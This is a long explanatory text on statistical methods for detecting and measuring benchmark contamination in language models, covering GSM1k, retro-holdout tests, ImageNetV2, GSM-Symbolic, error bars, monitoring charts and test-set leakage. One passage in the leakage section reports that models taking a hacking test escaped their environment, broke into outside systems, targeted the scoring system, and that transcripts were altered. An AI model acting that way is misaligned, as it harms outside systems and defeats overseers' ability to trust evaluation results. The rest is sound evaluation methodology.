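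The researchers asked each writer for a problem with a given number of steps and showed them three GSM8K problems of about that length as examples. The requested lengths had the same distribution as in GSM8K, and the writers did not use language models. They produced 2,108 problems. A second person then solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and 1,419 passed this check. A quality audit reduced the number to 1,375. The answers still tended to be slightly larger than GSM8K's, and models have more trouble with large numbers, so the researchers discarded problems until the sizes matched as closely as possible. This left 1,205 problems.

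Three checks suggested that the match was good. In one, people who had not written any of the problems looked at groups of five, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In another, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes and averaged 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. In the third, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, scored about equally well on both sets.

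None of these checks is very sensitive. With 14 people, the difference of 0.29 problems has a margin of error of about 0.8, so GSM1k could be somewhat harder than GSM8K or considerably easier. The comparison with the elementary-school pupil applies to GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B because they are so weak.

The main results are better evidence that the two sets are equally hard. The worst models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k, and most Phi and Mistral models scored lower at almost every size. But many other models, at all levels of ability, showed little or no drop. If GSM1k were much harder, their scores should have dropped too. This evidence would be weaker if it came only from the best models, because a model that gets nearly everything right on one set might do almost as well on a harder one.

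Zhang and colleagues also found that models assigning a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger gaps between their GSM8K and GSM1k scores, with a rank correlation of 0.36. There were clear exceptions, and even models with large gaps could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on GSM1k but still got more than half of it right.

### When two sets could pass for one

Haimes and colleagues set a stricter standard than a good match on a few features. Their "retro-holdout" is a set of new items that could pass for items the benchmark's builders wrote at the time and held back. The set must pass four statistical tests. Each tests the hypothesis that the old and new items come from the same source, and the set fails if any test rejects this hypothesis at the 5% level.

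One test compares the scores of models that predate the benchmark. Another trains BERT, a small language model, to sort items into old and new. In the third, people see three items and try to pick the new one. The last measures how similar in meaning the items within each set are, and compares this with random splits of the combined items.

Their set, Retro-Misconceptions, imitates TruthfulQA's unfiltered questions about common misconceptions. It passed all four tests, though the similarity test was close, with a p-value of 6.67% for the original questions. The results of the other three tests follow.

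| Test | Result | Expected if the sets are alike |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in score, GPT-NeoX-20B | −1.3 ± 2.8 points | 0 |
| Difference in score, Babbage-002 | −1.2 ± 7.4 points | 0 |
| Difference in score, Davinci-002 | −3.3 ± 8.0 points | 0 |
| Items that BERT sorts correctly | 53.7 ± 3.3% | 50% |
| New items that people pick out | 31.3 ± 7.1% | 33.3% |

The researchers then tested 20 newer models, and some scored up to 16 points higher on the original than on Retro-Misconceptions. The difference was 11.1 points for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. Haimes and colleagues consider this conclusive proof that public benchmarks inflate scores.

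That is too strong, because failing to reject a hypothesis does not show that it is true. Davinci-002's result is compatible with no difference in difficulty, but the margin also allows a difference of 11 points, about as large as GPT-4's gap. The 16-point gap is harder to explain by a difference in difficulty. The rule also creates an awkward incentive, because a small trial has wide margins, so a careless team is more likely to pass than a thorough one.

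An equivalence test requires evaluators to show that the variants are about as hard as the original, instead of assuming so unless they find a difference. They decide in advance how large a difference in difficulty they can tolerate, for example two points, and accept the variants only if the whole confidence interval lies between −2 and +2. None of the three models in the table would meet that standard. GPT-NeoX-20B comes closest, with an interval from −4.1 to +1.5. Meeting the standard takes many more items than failing to find a difference does.

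A set can also fail the retro-holdout tests and still be usable. Haimes and colleagues applied their method to 50 published GSM1k problems, and BERT could tell them from GSM8K problems slightly more often than chance would allow, though people had hardly been able to. The wording may have differed in some way that didn't make the problems any harder. The comparison of difficulty matters most for measuring a gap. Haimes and colleagues say that this comparison and a simple check by people would probably be sufficient if enough older models of varying ability were available.

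### ImageNetV2

ImageNet is a collection of labeled photographs that researchers have long used to test programs that recognize objects. Its builders searched websites such as Flickr for candidate pictures of each object, then kept the ones that a convincing majority of paid online workers said matched the label. Recht and colleagues repeated the process with Flickr photographs from about the same years to make a new test set of 10,000 images, ImageNetV2.

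Recht and colleagues controlled difficulty with the selection frequency, the share of workers who pick an image as an example of its label. A low frequency usually means that the picture is confusing or the label is wrong. They showed each old and new image to at least ten workers, then matched the new images' frequencies to those of the old images for every type of object. For example, if 40% of ImageNet's goldfish pictures had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures came from that range.

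The models still scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new images. One of the best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues doubted that overuse of the old test was the reason, because the ranking barely changed and the better models lost slightly less. Each additional point on ImageNet went with about 1.1 additional points on the new test. Developers had been adjusting their models to ImageNet for years, so overuse should have inflated the newest models' scores the most and given them the largest drops.

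The researchers also tried two other ways of choosing images from the same pool.

| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to ImageNet | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Ten highest frequencies for each label | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets contained correctly labeled photographs, yet the average score varied by about 14 points, so difficulty clearly had a large effect. The first row remained puzzling. ImageNet's own images had an average frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment, so the matched set should have been slightly easier, but it was much harder.

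### How careful matching made the images harder

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) traced most of the drop to the matching step. An image's true selection frequency is the share of all workers who would pick it, and ten workers give only a rough estimate of that share. An image that eight out of ten workers pick could be a clear picture that got slightly fewer picks than expected or an unclear one that got more. Which is more likely depends on where the image came from.

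An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 90% of all workers would pick a clear picture and 60% would pick an unclear one. ImageNet has already been through one round of selection, so 80% of its pictures are clear, while only 20% of the new candidates are. Eight picks out of ten have a probability of 0.194 for a clear picture and 0.121 for an unclear one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a picture with eight picks is clear is

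ImageNet: (0.8 × 0.194) / (0.8 × 0.194 + 0.2 × 0.121) ≈ 0.87

New candidates: (0.2 × 0.194) / (0.2 × 0.194 + 0.8 × 0.121) ≈ 0.29

The two groups have identical measurements, but their true frequencies average about 86% and 69%. Matching them picture by picture produces a harder new set, even though no worker's judgment is biased. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the regressional effect, in which selecting for a high reading also selects for luck. If the candidates had been clearer than ImageNet's pictures on average, the new set would have been too easy.

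More workers reduce the bias but do not remove it. In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues show that matching with n workers per image gives a blend of the intended set and the unselected candidates, in which the candidates' share is

(α + β) / (n + α + β)

where α and β describe how the true frequencies of the candidates are spread. If both equal 2, the share is 29% with ten workers and 9% with forty.

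To test the explanation, they showed both sets of images to new workers, with 40 judgments per image. ImageNet's pictures now averaged 85.2% and ImageNetV2's 80.7%, so the new set, which had scored slightly higher in the first experiment, now scored 4.5 points lower. Both averages were well above the earlier ones, probably because the researchers paid more and accepted only workers with good records. They therefore looked for the same bias in Recht and colleagues' data. Matching with five workers instead of ten increased the models' drop from about 12 points to 14, as the explanation predicts. When they matched images on five judgments and checked them against the rest, the first five had overestimated the frequency by 2 to 3 points.

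They then estimated how the models would have scored if the true frequencies had matched. Reweighting the new images by the 40-worker frequencies cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Some bias remained because 40 judgments are also an imperfect measure. The jackknife, a standard correction, estimates this bias by leaving out one worker's judgment at a time, and it brought the drop down to 4.6. A statistical model of the true frequencies gave their final figure of 3.6 points, with a margin of 1.5. By this estimate, the matching error explains 8.1 of the 11.7 points.

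Nobody has established the cause of the other 3.6 points. Some workers select more images than others regardless of what they are shown. The analysis ignores this, and it could account for more of the drop. Workers also approved ImageNet's images in two periods, possibly by different standards, but approved the new images in only one. Overuse of the original test may also have contributed, and the correction weakens Recht and colleagues' argument against that explanation. After the correction, each additional point on ImageNet goes with 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new test, so better models no longer clearly lose less accuracy, though they don't lose more either.

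If people writing test variants try each draft on ten people and keep the drafts whose solve rates match the original's, they are matching partly on luck. A second trial of the chosen items, with new people, gives an unbiased estimate of how hard those items are. The first trial can't, because the writers used its results to choose the items. Matching on an exact feature, such as the size of the answer in GSM1k, doesn't carry this risk.

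### GSM-Symbolic

Templates should make matching easier, because each variant keeps the original's reasoning and changes only the details. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers. They kept the numbers in ranges close to the original values and added conditions, such as divisibility, so that the answers would be whole numbers. They filled each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 problems, and tested 25 models on them.

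The scores varied from set to set, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original 100 problems was high compared with the scores on the variants. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation for the drop. They also proposed a much broader hypothesis, that current models can't reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

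The variation between sets does not by itself support that hypothesis. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, its scores on sets of 100 problems will have a standard deviation of 4 points. The best and worst of 50 such sets will typically be about 18 points apart. The expected range is somewhat smaller when some problems are harder than others, as they are here, but we would still expect ranges of 12 and 15 points from a model that makes occasional slips.

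The count of 21 out of 25 looks more convincing, but the 25 results are closer to one piece of evidence than to 25. Every model took the same 100 original problems, and if those happen to be slightly easier than the average variant, nearly all the models will do better on them. The probability of a result at least this lopsided in favor of the original is about 1 in 2,200 if each model independently has an even chance of doing better on either set, but the shared problems break that independence. The best sign that something other than difficulty contributed to the drop is that it was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8b and larger for models such as Gemma2-9B.

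Other researchers soon raised statistical objections. *Towards more rigorous evaluations* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2024) criticized the lack of careful analysis in research on language models, and its ICLR Blogposts version, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, used GSM-Symbolic as the main example. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 openly available models and argues that the original conclusion has a weak statistical basis. For many individual models, the difference in accuracy between the original and the variants was not statistically significant. That does not show that the two are equally hard, for the same reason that passing a retro-holdout test does not.

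Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmark papers they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They recommend that anyone who adapts an existing benchmark report scores on both versions and explain what changed.

A more recent rerun on LessWrong, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), used ten variants of each of the 100 templates. A model that misunderstands the underlying puzzle may fail all ten variants, so they don't count as independent problems, and the analysis resampled whole templates to calculate the margins of error. It describes the benchmark as saturated by frontier models, meaning that they get nearly everything right. Such results show that these models can handle elementary arithmetic with changed numbers, but scores this high leave almost no room for a gap between the original problems and the variants.

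### Correcting the gap with a reference model

Variants rarely turn out exactly as hard as the original. Evaluators can correct for this by subtracting a reference model's drop from the suspect model's, as with the control model for contest problems. If the suspect model falls from 92% to 80% and the reference model from 70% to 64%, 6 points remain unexplained.

Harder items can't lower every model's score by the same number of points when some scores are near the top of the scale. A model at 98% gets only 2% of items wrong, and a slight increase in difficulty might lower its score by one point, while a model at 70% could lose six. Comparing scores in log-odds avoids this problem. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and this scale stretches out as p approaches 0 or 100%.

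| | Original | Variants | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 92% | 80% | 12 | 1.06 |
| Reference model | 70% | 64% | 6 | 0.27 |
| Unexplained | | | 6 | 0.78 |

On this scale, the difference in difficulty explains only about a quarter of the suspect's drop, instead of half. Subtracting 0.27 from the suspect's original log-odds of 2.44 and converting back to a percentage gives about 89.8%, the score a model without exposure would have had on the variants. The suspect scored 80%, so nearly 10 points are unexplained, compared with 6 when the drops are measured directly in points.

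Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that shows why a stretched scale is reasonable. Give every system a skill s and every item a difficulty. If the difficulties on a test follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the chance of a right answer rises along a similar curve as skill exceeds difficulty, then

score = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. Undoing Φ puts the score on the probit scale, which has nearly the same shape as log-odds. If a new test has the same spread of difficulties but a higher mean, every system drops by the same amount on that scale. In points, systems in the middle lose the most and those near 0 or 100% the least.

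We can check this with the CIFAR-10 results from Recht and colleagues. They found no sign that better models had more inflated scores, so the drops should mostly reflect harder images. The log-odds here are calculated from their published scores.

| Model | Original | New images | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.78 |
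| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 0.92 |
| Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1.06 |

The drop in points is more than four times as large for the weakest model as for the best, while the drops in log-odds differ by about a third. Subtracting the weakest model's drop in points from the best model's original score would predict 85.9% on the new images, almost 10 points too low. An evaluator who corrected in points could therefore miss a large effect of exposure in a strong model. Making the same correction in log-odds would predict 96.6%, only 1.1 points too high, but this would make a model with no exposure look as if it might have had some. The two tests may differ in their spread of difficulties as well as in their mean, which would make the drop vary between models.

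Evaluators could estimate that pattern instead of assuming it by testing several reference models of different abilities. They could plot each model's log-odds on the variants against its log-odds on the original, fit a line to the reference models, and see how far below it the suspect falls. Strong enough reference models are hard to find, because models that predate a benchmark are usually weaker than the suspect. The line then has to extend beyond the data, into the range where the choice of scale matters most.

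## How many items are needed to tell a gap from noise

Even if the variants and the originals are equally hard, a model will rarely get the same score on both, because each score comes from a limited number of items and another selection of equally good items would have given a different score. Before interpreting a gap, evaluators need to know how large a gap chance alone would produce.

### The margin on a score and on a gap

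Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's items as a random draw from a much larger population of possible items. The quantity of interest is p, the model's pass rate on that whole population. If each item scores 1 or 0, the variance of one item's score (its average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The average of n independent items has a variance n times smaller, and its square root is the standard error:

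SE of a score = √(p(1 − p)/n)

When two scores come from separate sets of items, their variances add:

SE of a difference = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

An estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time, so evaluators usually call that distance the 95% margin. These are the values, in percentage points, for a model whose true pass rate is 85% on both sets.

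| Items per set | SE of each score | SE of the difference | 95% margin on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.3 | 16.0 | 31.3 |
| 164 (as in HumanEval) | 2.8 | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.1 |

The first row is only a rough guide. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against such formulas for fewer than a few hundred items, because the margins are usually much too small. If a model solves all ten items, for example, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a model with a true pass rate of 74% would also solve all ten about one time in 20.

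### Partial credit and repeated runs

Partial credit can make the margin smaller. Scores from 0 to 1 that average p have a variance of at most p(1 − p), which they reach only when every score is 0 or 1. With all-or-nothing grading, an average of 85% gives a standard deviation of 0.36 and a margin of about 31 points on ten problems. If HumanEval_T's partial-credit scores had a standard deviation of 0.20, the margin would be about 18 points.

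We can estimate the actual margins from the scatter among HumanEval_T's five variant sets. If the original problems were like the variants, HumanEval would behave like a sixth set. Its score should then usually fall within 2.78 × s × √(1 + 1/5) of the five-set average, where s is the standard deviation of the five scores and 2.78 replaces 1.96 because five scores give only a rough estimate of s. With Bradbury and More's published scores, this margin ranges from 15 points for GPT-4o to 27 for Claude 3.5. None of the four gaps is larger than its margin. Llama 3.1's gap of 13.75 points comes closest to its margin, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

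Bradbury and More averaged five runs, which removes some of the noise but not the part that comes from having few items. Miller's formula separates the two. If the model answers every item K times,

variance of the score = (V + S/K)/n

where V is the variance of the pass rate from item to item and S is the average variance among answers to the same item. Extra runs reduce only S/K. Suppose the items' pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so that V is 1/12 and S is 1/6. Two runs then cut the total variance by a third and six runs cut it by five ninths, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

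Setting the temperature to zero makes a model give its most likely answer every time. That eliminates S, but Miller advises against using it to reduce variance. On a true-or-false test, a 60% chance of a correct answer becomes 100%, and a 40% chance becomes 0%. V triples to 1/4, the previous sum of V and S, and extra runs can't reduce it.

Grading can add noise that neither formula includes. Many benchmarks use a second language model as the judge, so their scores depend on which model is chosen and how its instructions are worded. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that, in two applications, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than ones that included this variation.

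### Pairing each original with its variant

When each variant is based on a particular original item, evaluators can compare the two pair by pair. Models tend to solve both items in a pair or neither, so much of the noise from the choice of topics cancels out.

Score each pair +1 if the model solves only the original, −1 if it solves only the variant, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the gap, d. Their squares are 1 for every pair on which the model solves exactly one item, so the average square is the share of such pairs, q. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which gives

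SE of a paired gap = √((q − d²)/n)

Suppose a model solves 85% of the originals and 80% of the variants. It solves only the original in 8.5% of pairs and only the variant in 3.5%, so the gap d is 5 percentage points and the share of pairs with different results, q, is 12%. With 164 pairs, the standard error of the gap is 2.7 points. It would be 4.2 points if the variants were unrelated to the originals.

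Researchers more often use pairing to compare two models on the same items, and the arithmetic is the same. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that, without pairing, two typical models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging many runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing original items with their variants may help less, because changing the details can change which items are hard.

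### How many pairs to plan for

A test whose margin just equals the true gap will miss the gap half the time, because half of all measurements fall below the true value. Power is the probability of detecting a gap that exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. With a two-sided 5% test, that requires the gap to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for the number of pairs gives

n = 2.80² × (q − d²)/d²

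Detecting a 5-point drop with q = 12% takes 7.85 × 0.1175/0.0025, or about 370 pairs. With unrelated sets, detecting the same drop would take about 900 items in each. The number of pairs needed depends heavily on both the size of the drop and q.

| True drop | q = 12% | q = 20% | q = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,040 | 1,740 | 2,610 |
| 5 points | 370 | 620 | 930 |
| 10 points | 90 | 150 | 230 |

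Evaluators have to estimate q before the test, from a pilot or from earlier models. With a q of 12%, even a complete variant of HumanEval (164 pairs) could reliably detect only drops of about 7.4 points or more.

Ten pairs are too few for the formula, but an exact test is possible. If there is no real gap, each pair on which the model solves exactly one item is equally likely to favor the original or the variant. If six such pairs all favor the original, the two-sided p-value is 0.03, and if only five do, it is 0.06. With pass-or-fail grading and ten pairs, the smallest drop that is significant at the 5% level is therefore 60 percentage points.

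Correcting the suspect model's gap with a reference model's gap adds the reference model's noise. If the two gaps are about equally noisy and their errors are unrelated, detecting an unexplained gap of 5 points takes roughly 740 pairs instead of 370. The real number may be lower because both models take the same items, so some of the noise cancels.

A similar calculation can show that a benchmark is too small for the comparisons people make with it. *PolyRoute* (2026) describes a benchmark with 322 test items, on which the five best fine-tuned systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of items. At the stricter 1% significance level, the benchmark can only detect differences of about 3.6 points or more, but the largest gap among those systems is 2.8 points.

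### Several variants of one template

Ten variants of one template carry much less information than ten independent problems, which is why the GSM-Symbolic rerun resampled whole templates. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for items that come in related groups. Add up the deviations from the overall average within each template, square each template's total, and combine them:

clustered SE = (1/n) × √(Σ over templates of (Σ over variants of (s − s̄))²)

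where s is the score on one variant and s̄ is the average over all n variants. In this invented example, a model solves 14 of 20 variants, so s̄ is 0.7.

| Template | Variants solved | Total deviation | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| B | 5 of 5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| C | 4 of 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 of 5 | −3.5 | 12.25 |

The squares add up to 17, so the clustered standard error is √17/20, or 20.6 points. The ordinary formula, which treats items as independent, gives 10.2 points. In real data, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one for DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times for MGSM, which repeats mathematics problems in several languages.

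For a gap, s is the difference between the original's score and the variant's. Differences that share an original are correlated even if the variants' scores aren't, because one lucky success on the original raises all of them. A simple solution is to average the variants of each template and count one difference per template. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, uses the template as its unit of analysis in this way.

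Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how reusing templates affects the spread of scores on GSM-Symbolic, using a small mathematics model. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants each of ten templates. In the second design, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

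The design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the standard measure of the loss, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between scores on variants of the same template. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, so the design effect for ten variants is 7.66, and the 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. If HumanEval_T's variants are equally similar, its 50 variants from ten templates also carry about as much information as 13 independent problems. At this ρ, increasing the number of variants per template from five to ten lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

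Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters, so even the 20.6 points in the example are probably an underestimate. In Qiu's test with ten templates, resampling whole templates gave intervals that contained the true score 85% of the time. Qiu recommends estimating ρ from other data, either a pilot with at least 15 source questions or earlier systems' results, and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. The wider intervals contained the true score at least 93% of the time. But ρ depends on the model as well as the benchmark, so a value from one model may not suit another.

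### Four drops are not four trials

All four models in Bradbury and More's experiment scored lower on the variants. If each model independently had an even chance of scoring higher or lower, all four would score lower one time in 16, so the result is suggestive but not strong evidence. But the models, like those tested on GSM-Symbolic, all took the same problems, so their results were not independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between the chance errors in their gaps, all four would score lower one time in five.

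Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often agree even on questions they both get wrong, especially when both are accurate overall. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' errors in forecasting events had an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, averaging four models reduces noise only as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. Forecasting is a different task from programming, and pairing removes some of the shared error, so the correlation for HumanEval_T could be lower.

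Testing more models also produces more false alarms. If you test 20 uncontaminated models independently at the 5% level, the chance that at least one shows a significant gap is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. When the models share test items, false alarms tend to occur together, so several significant gaps are not much more convincing than one.

Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, even when the tests share items. For m models, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, only the first model counts as significant, because 0.02 is larger than 0.05/3. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the models it flags, and would flag three here. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a first screening, while Holm's method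 is better for publicly accusing a particular model of contamination.

Both corrections have to include every model tested. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies both to every pair so that users can't correct only for the comparisons they want to report.

### Monitoring the gap over time

A benchmark that is sound at release can leak later, and a provider can update a model without changing its name. Evaluators can record a baseline gap at release, repeat the measurement at fixed intervals, and decide in advance what result will trigger an investigation.

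A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, plots each new measurement against a center line and two limits. According to NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, the limits are usually three standard deviations from the center. If the measurements follow a bell curve and the process hasn't changed, a point falls outside the limits about 0.27% of the time, or about once in 370 measurements.

The baseline should be an average of many runs, because an error in the center line makes every later month look like a shift. Repeated runs also provide σ. The standard error from the earlier formulas is the wrong value for σ because it includes luck in the choice of items, which stays the same if the items do. But a new model version may solve different items, so some of that luck returns with each update. It is therefore safer to estimate σ from several ordinary updates than from a single unchanged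 version.

If the baseline gap is 2.0 points and σ is 1.0, the limits are −1.0 and 5.0. A gap above 5.0 triggers an investigation. So does one below −1.0, because leaked variants could shrink the gap.

These limits catch large shifts quickly but small ones slowly. According to the software company SigmaXL, a shift of one σ takes an average of about 44 measurements to trigger an alarm, which is more than three and a half years of monthly tests. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small excesses. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) gives the rule as

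Uᵢ = max(0, Uᵢ₋₁ + Xᵢ − μ₀ − K)

where Xᵢ is the latest gap, μ₀ is the baseline and K is an allowance for noise. An alarm occurs when U exceeds a limit H. Common settings are K = 0.5σ and H = 5σ, which here are 0.5 and 5.0. The next table applies them to two invented histories.

| Month | Gap, sudden shift | U | Gap, slow trend | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
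| 3 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | **5.6** | 3.2 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.9 | **5.6** | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 6 | **5.3** | **8.4** | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 4.7 | **10.6** | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| 8 | **5.2** | **13.3** | 4.4 | **6.1** |

The sudden shift crosses the ordinary limit immediately, in month 4, and the CUSUM detects it in month 5. The slow trend never crosses the ordinary limit, but the CUSUM detects it in month 8. After an alarm, evaluators can look back to the last month when U was zero, because the change probably began soon after. If the gaps have stayed at a new level since then, as in the first history, evaluators might suspect a particular update or a change in the test software. A steady climb suggests a gradual cause, such as copies of the test items spreading online.

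Adding rules about patterns inside the limits can also catch slow changes. SQC Online's *Western Electric Company (WECO) Rules* lists one that triggers an alarm when four of the last five points are more than one σ from the center on the same side. This rule would have detected the slow trend in month 7, a month before the CUSUM did. But each added rule also adds false alarms. In an example from Analyse-it's *shewhart control chart rules*, three extra rules raise the false alarm rate from one in 370 points to one in about 92. The Analyse-it page advises choosing the rules before looking at the chart.

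The testing setup can drift too. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tested whether further training had changed models' behavior and found that results for an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers. Kaplan ran the unmodified model in every session as a control. Evaluators who monitor a gap can do the same with an old model whose weights they have kept. If the old model's gap also jumps in month 4, the cause is probably the testing setup rather than the model they are monitoring.

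## Keeping the test set held out

New test items can reveal memorized answers only as long as they stay out of models' training data and developers don't use the scores to choose between models. Both conditions are hard to maintain because evaluators have to show the model the questions and usually report the score to people who want it to rise.

### How test items leak

Publishing a test set is the most direct way for it to end up in training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones, but their scores jumped at around 100 copies. The gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

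That was heavy contamination, since 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text. The uncontaminated models also solved almost none of the problems, so a more capable model might learn something from leaked solutions that it could apply to altered problems.

A canary string is a long, random piece of text that a benchmark's builders put in every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. If a finished model can complete the string, it has probably trained on at least one such document. But the filter works only if developers run it, and it misses any question that someone copied into a forum post without the string. BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, had a canary string, yet OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data.

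Copies also spread when researchers post full transcripts of their tests. Evaluators can distribute test items in encrypted archives, search the web for distinctive phrases and ask websites to remove any copies. These searches miss translations and private collections, and removing a page doesn't remove it from training data that developers have already gathered.

If a model runs only on its developer's servers, evaluators must send the developer the test questions. The developer can promise not to store them or train on them, but outsiders can rarely verify this. Evaluators can withhold the answers, though the developer's staff or a stronger model may be able to work them out. Evaluators can avoid the problem by running the model on their own machines, but few developers of leading models allow this.

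Contractors who write or review test items may reuse an item for another client or paste it into a chatbot to check the answer. Evaluators can give each contractor only a small share of the items and prohibit using outside models. They can also vary an irrelevant detail in each reviewer's copy, so that they can trace a leaked copy to the reviewer who received it. Contractors can still reuse items they remember.

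Isolating agents usually keeps them from finding answers during the test, but it failed in July 2026, when models taking a test of hacking skill escaped their environment and broke into outside systems. Angulo and colleagues note that accounts of the incident differ. OpenAI first said the models had reached an answer key, while an independent investigation found that they were targeting the scoring system. Investigators also found altered transcripts, so evaluators need a separate record of traffic in and out of the environment. Such a record can detect an escape but can't prevent one.

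Private grading protects against several of these leaks. The organizers keep the answers and the grading program, and return only scores. But outsiders then can't find faulty answers or check that the organizers treat every company alike. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators who hide parts of their process, including companies that curate their own leaderboards. Organizers can let a few auditors inspect the items under an agreement, but each auditor could also leak them.

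### Leakage through scores alone

A developer who never sees a single question can still overfit to a test by using its scores to choose between models. Suppose k models all have the same true pass rate p and their errors are independent. The expected score of the best one is approximately

p + cₖ × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of items and cₖ is the expected largest value among k draws from a standard bell curve. For 100 models, cₖ is about 2.5. On 164 items at 85% accuracy, the standard error is 2.8 points, so the winner looks about 7 points better than it is. The following table gives the expected excess for other cases at the same accuracy.

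| Models compared | 164 items | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 points | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 9.0 | 3.7 | 1.2 |

Scoring the winner once on fresh items removes this excess, provided that the developer does not then go back and choose a different model.

Submissions do more damage when they are built using earlier scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a competition with yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. The kept sets are, on average, right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages.

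With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 random submissions, the best single submission would be expected to score about 52.6% and the majority vote about 61%, though the majority vote's true accuracy on new questions would still be 50%. With k submissions and n hidden answers, the error from the majority-vote attack grows roughly with √(k/n), while the error from picking the best submission grows with √(log k / n).

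Few developers would do this deliberately, but ordinary tuning also uses earlier scores. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning training settings on test data as common practice. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) notes that the usual error formulas stop applying once test results influence the choice of model, even if the test set is hidden and no item has leaked.

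### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is a leaderboard that gives participants less information. The organizers choose a margin and handle each submission as follows.

1. Score the submission on the hidden items.
2. Compare the result with the participant's best published score.
3. If the result is better by more than the margin, round it to the nearest multiple of the margin and publish it as the new best.
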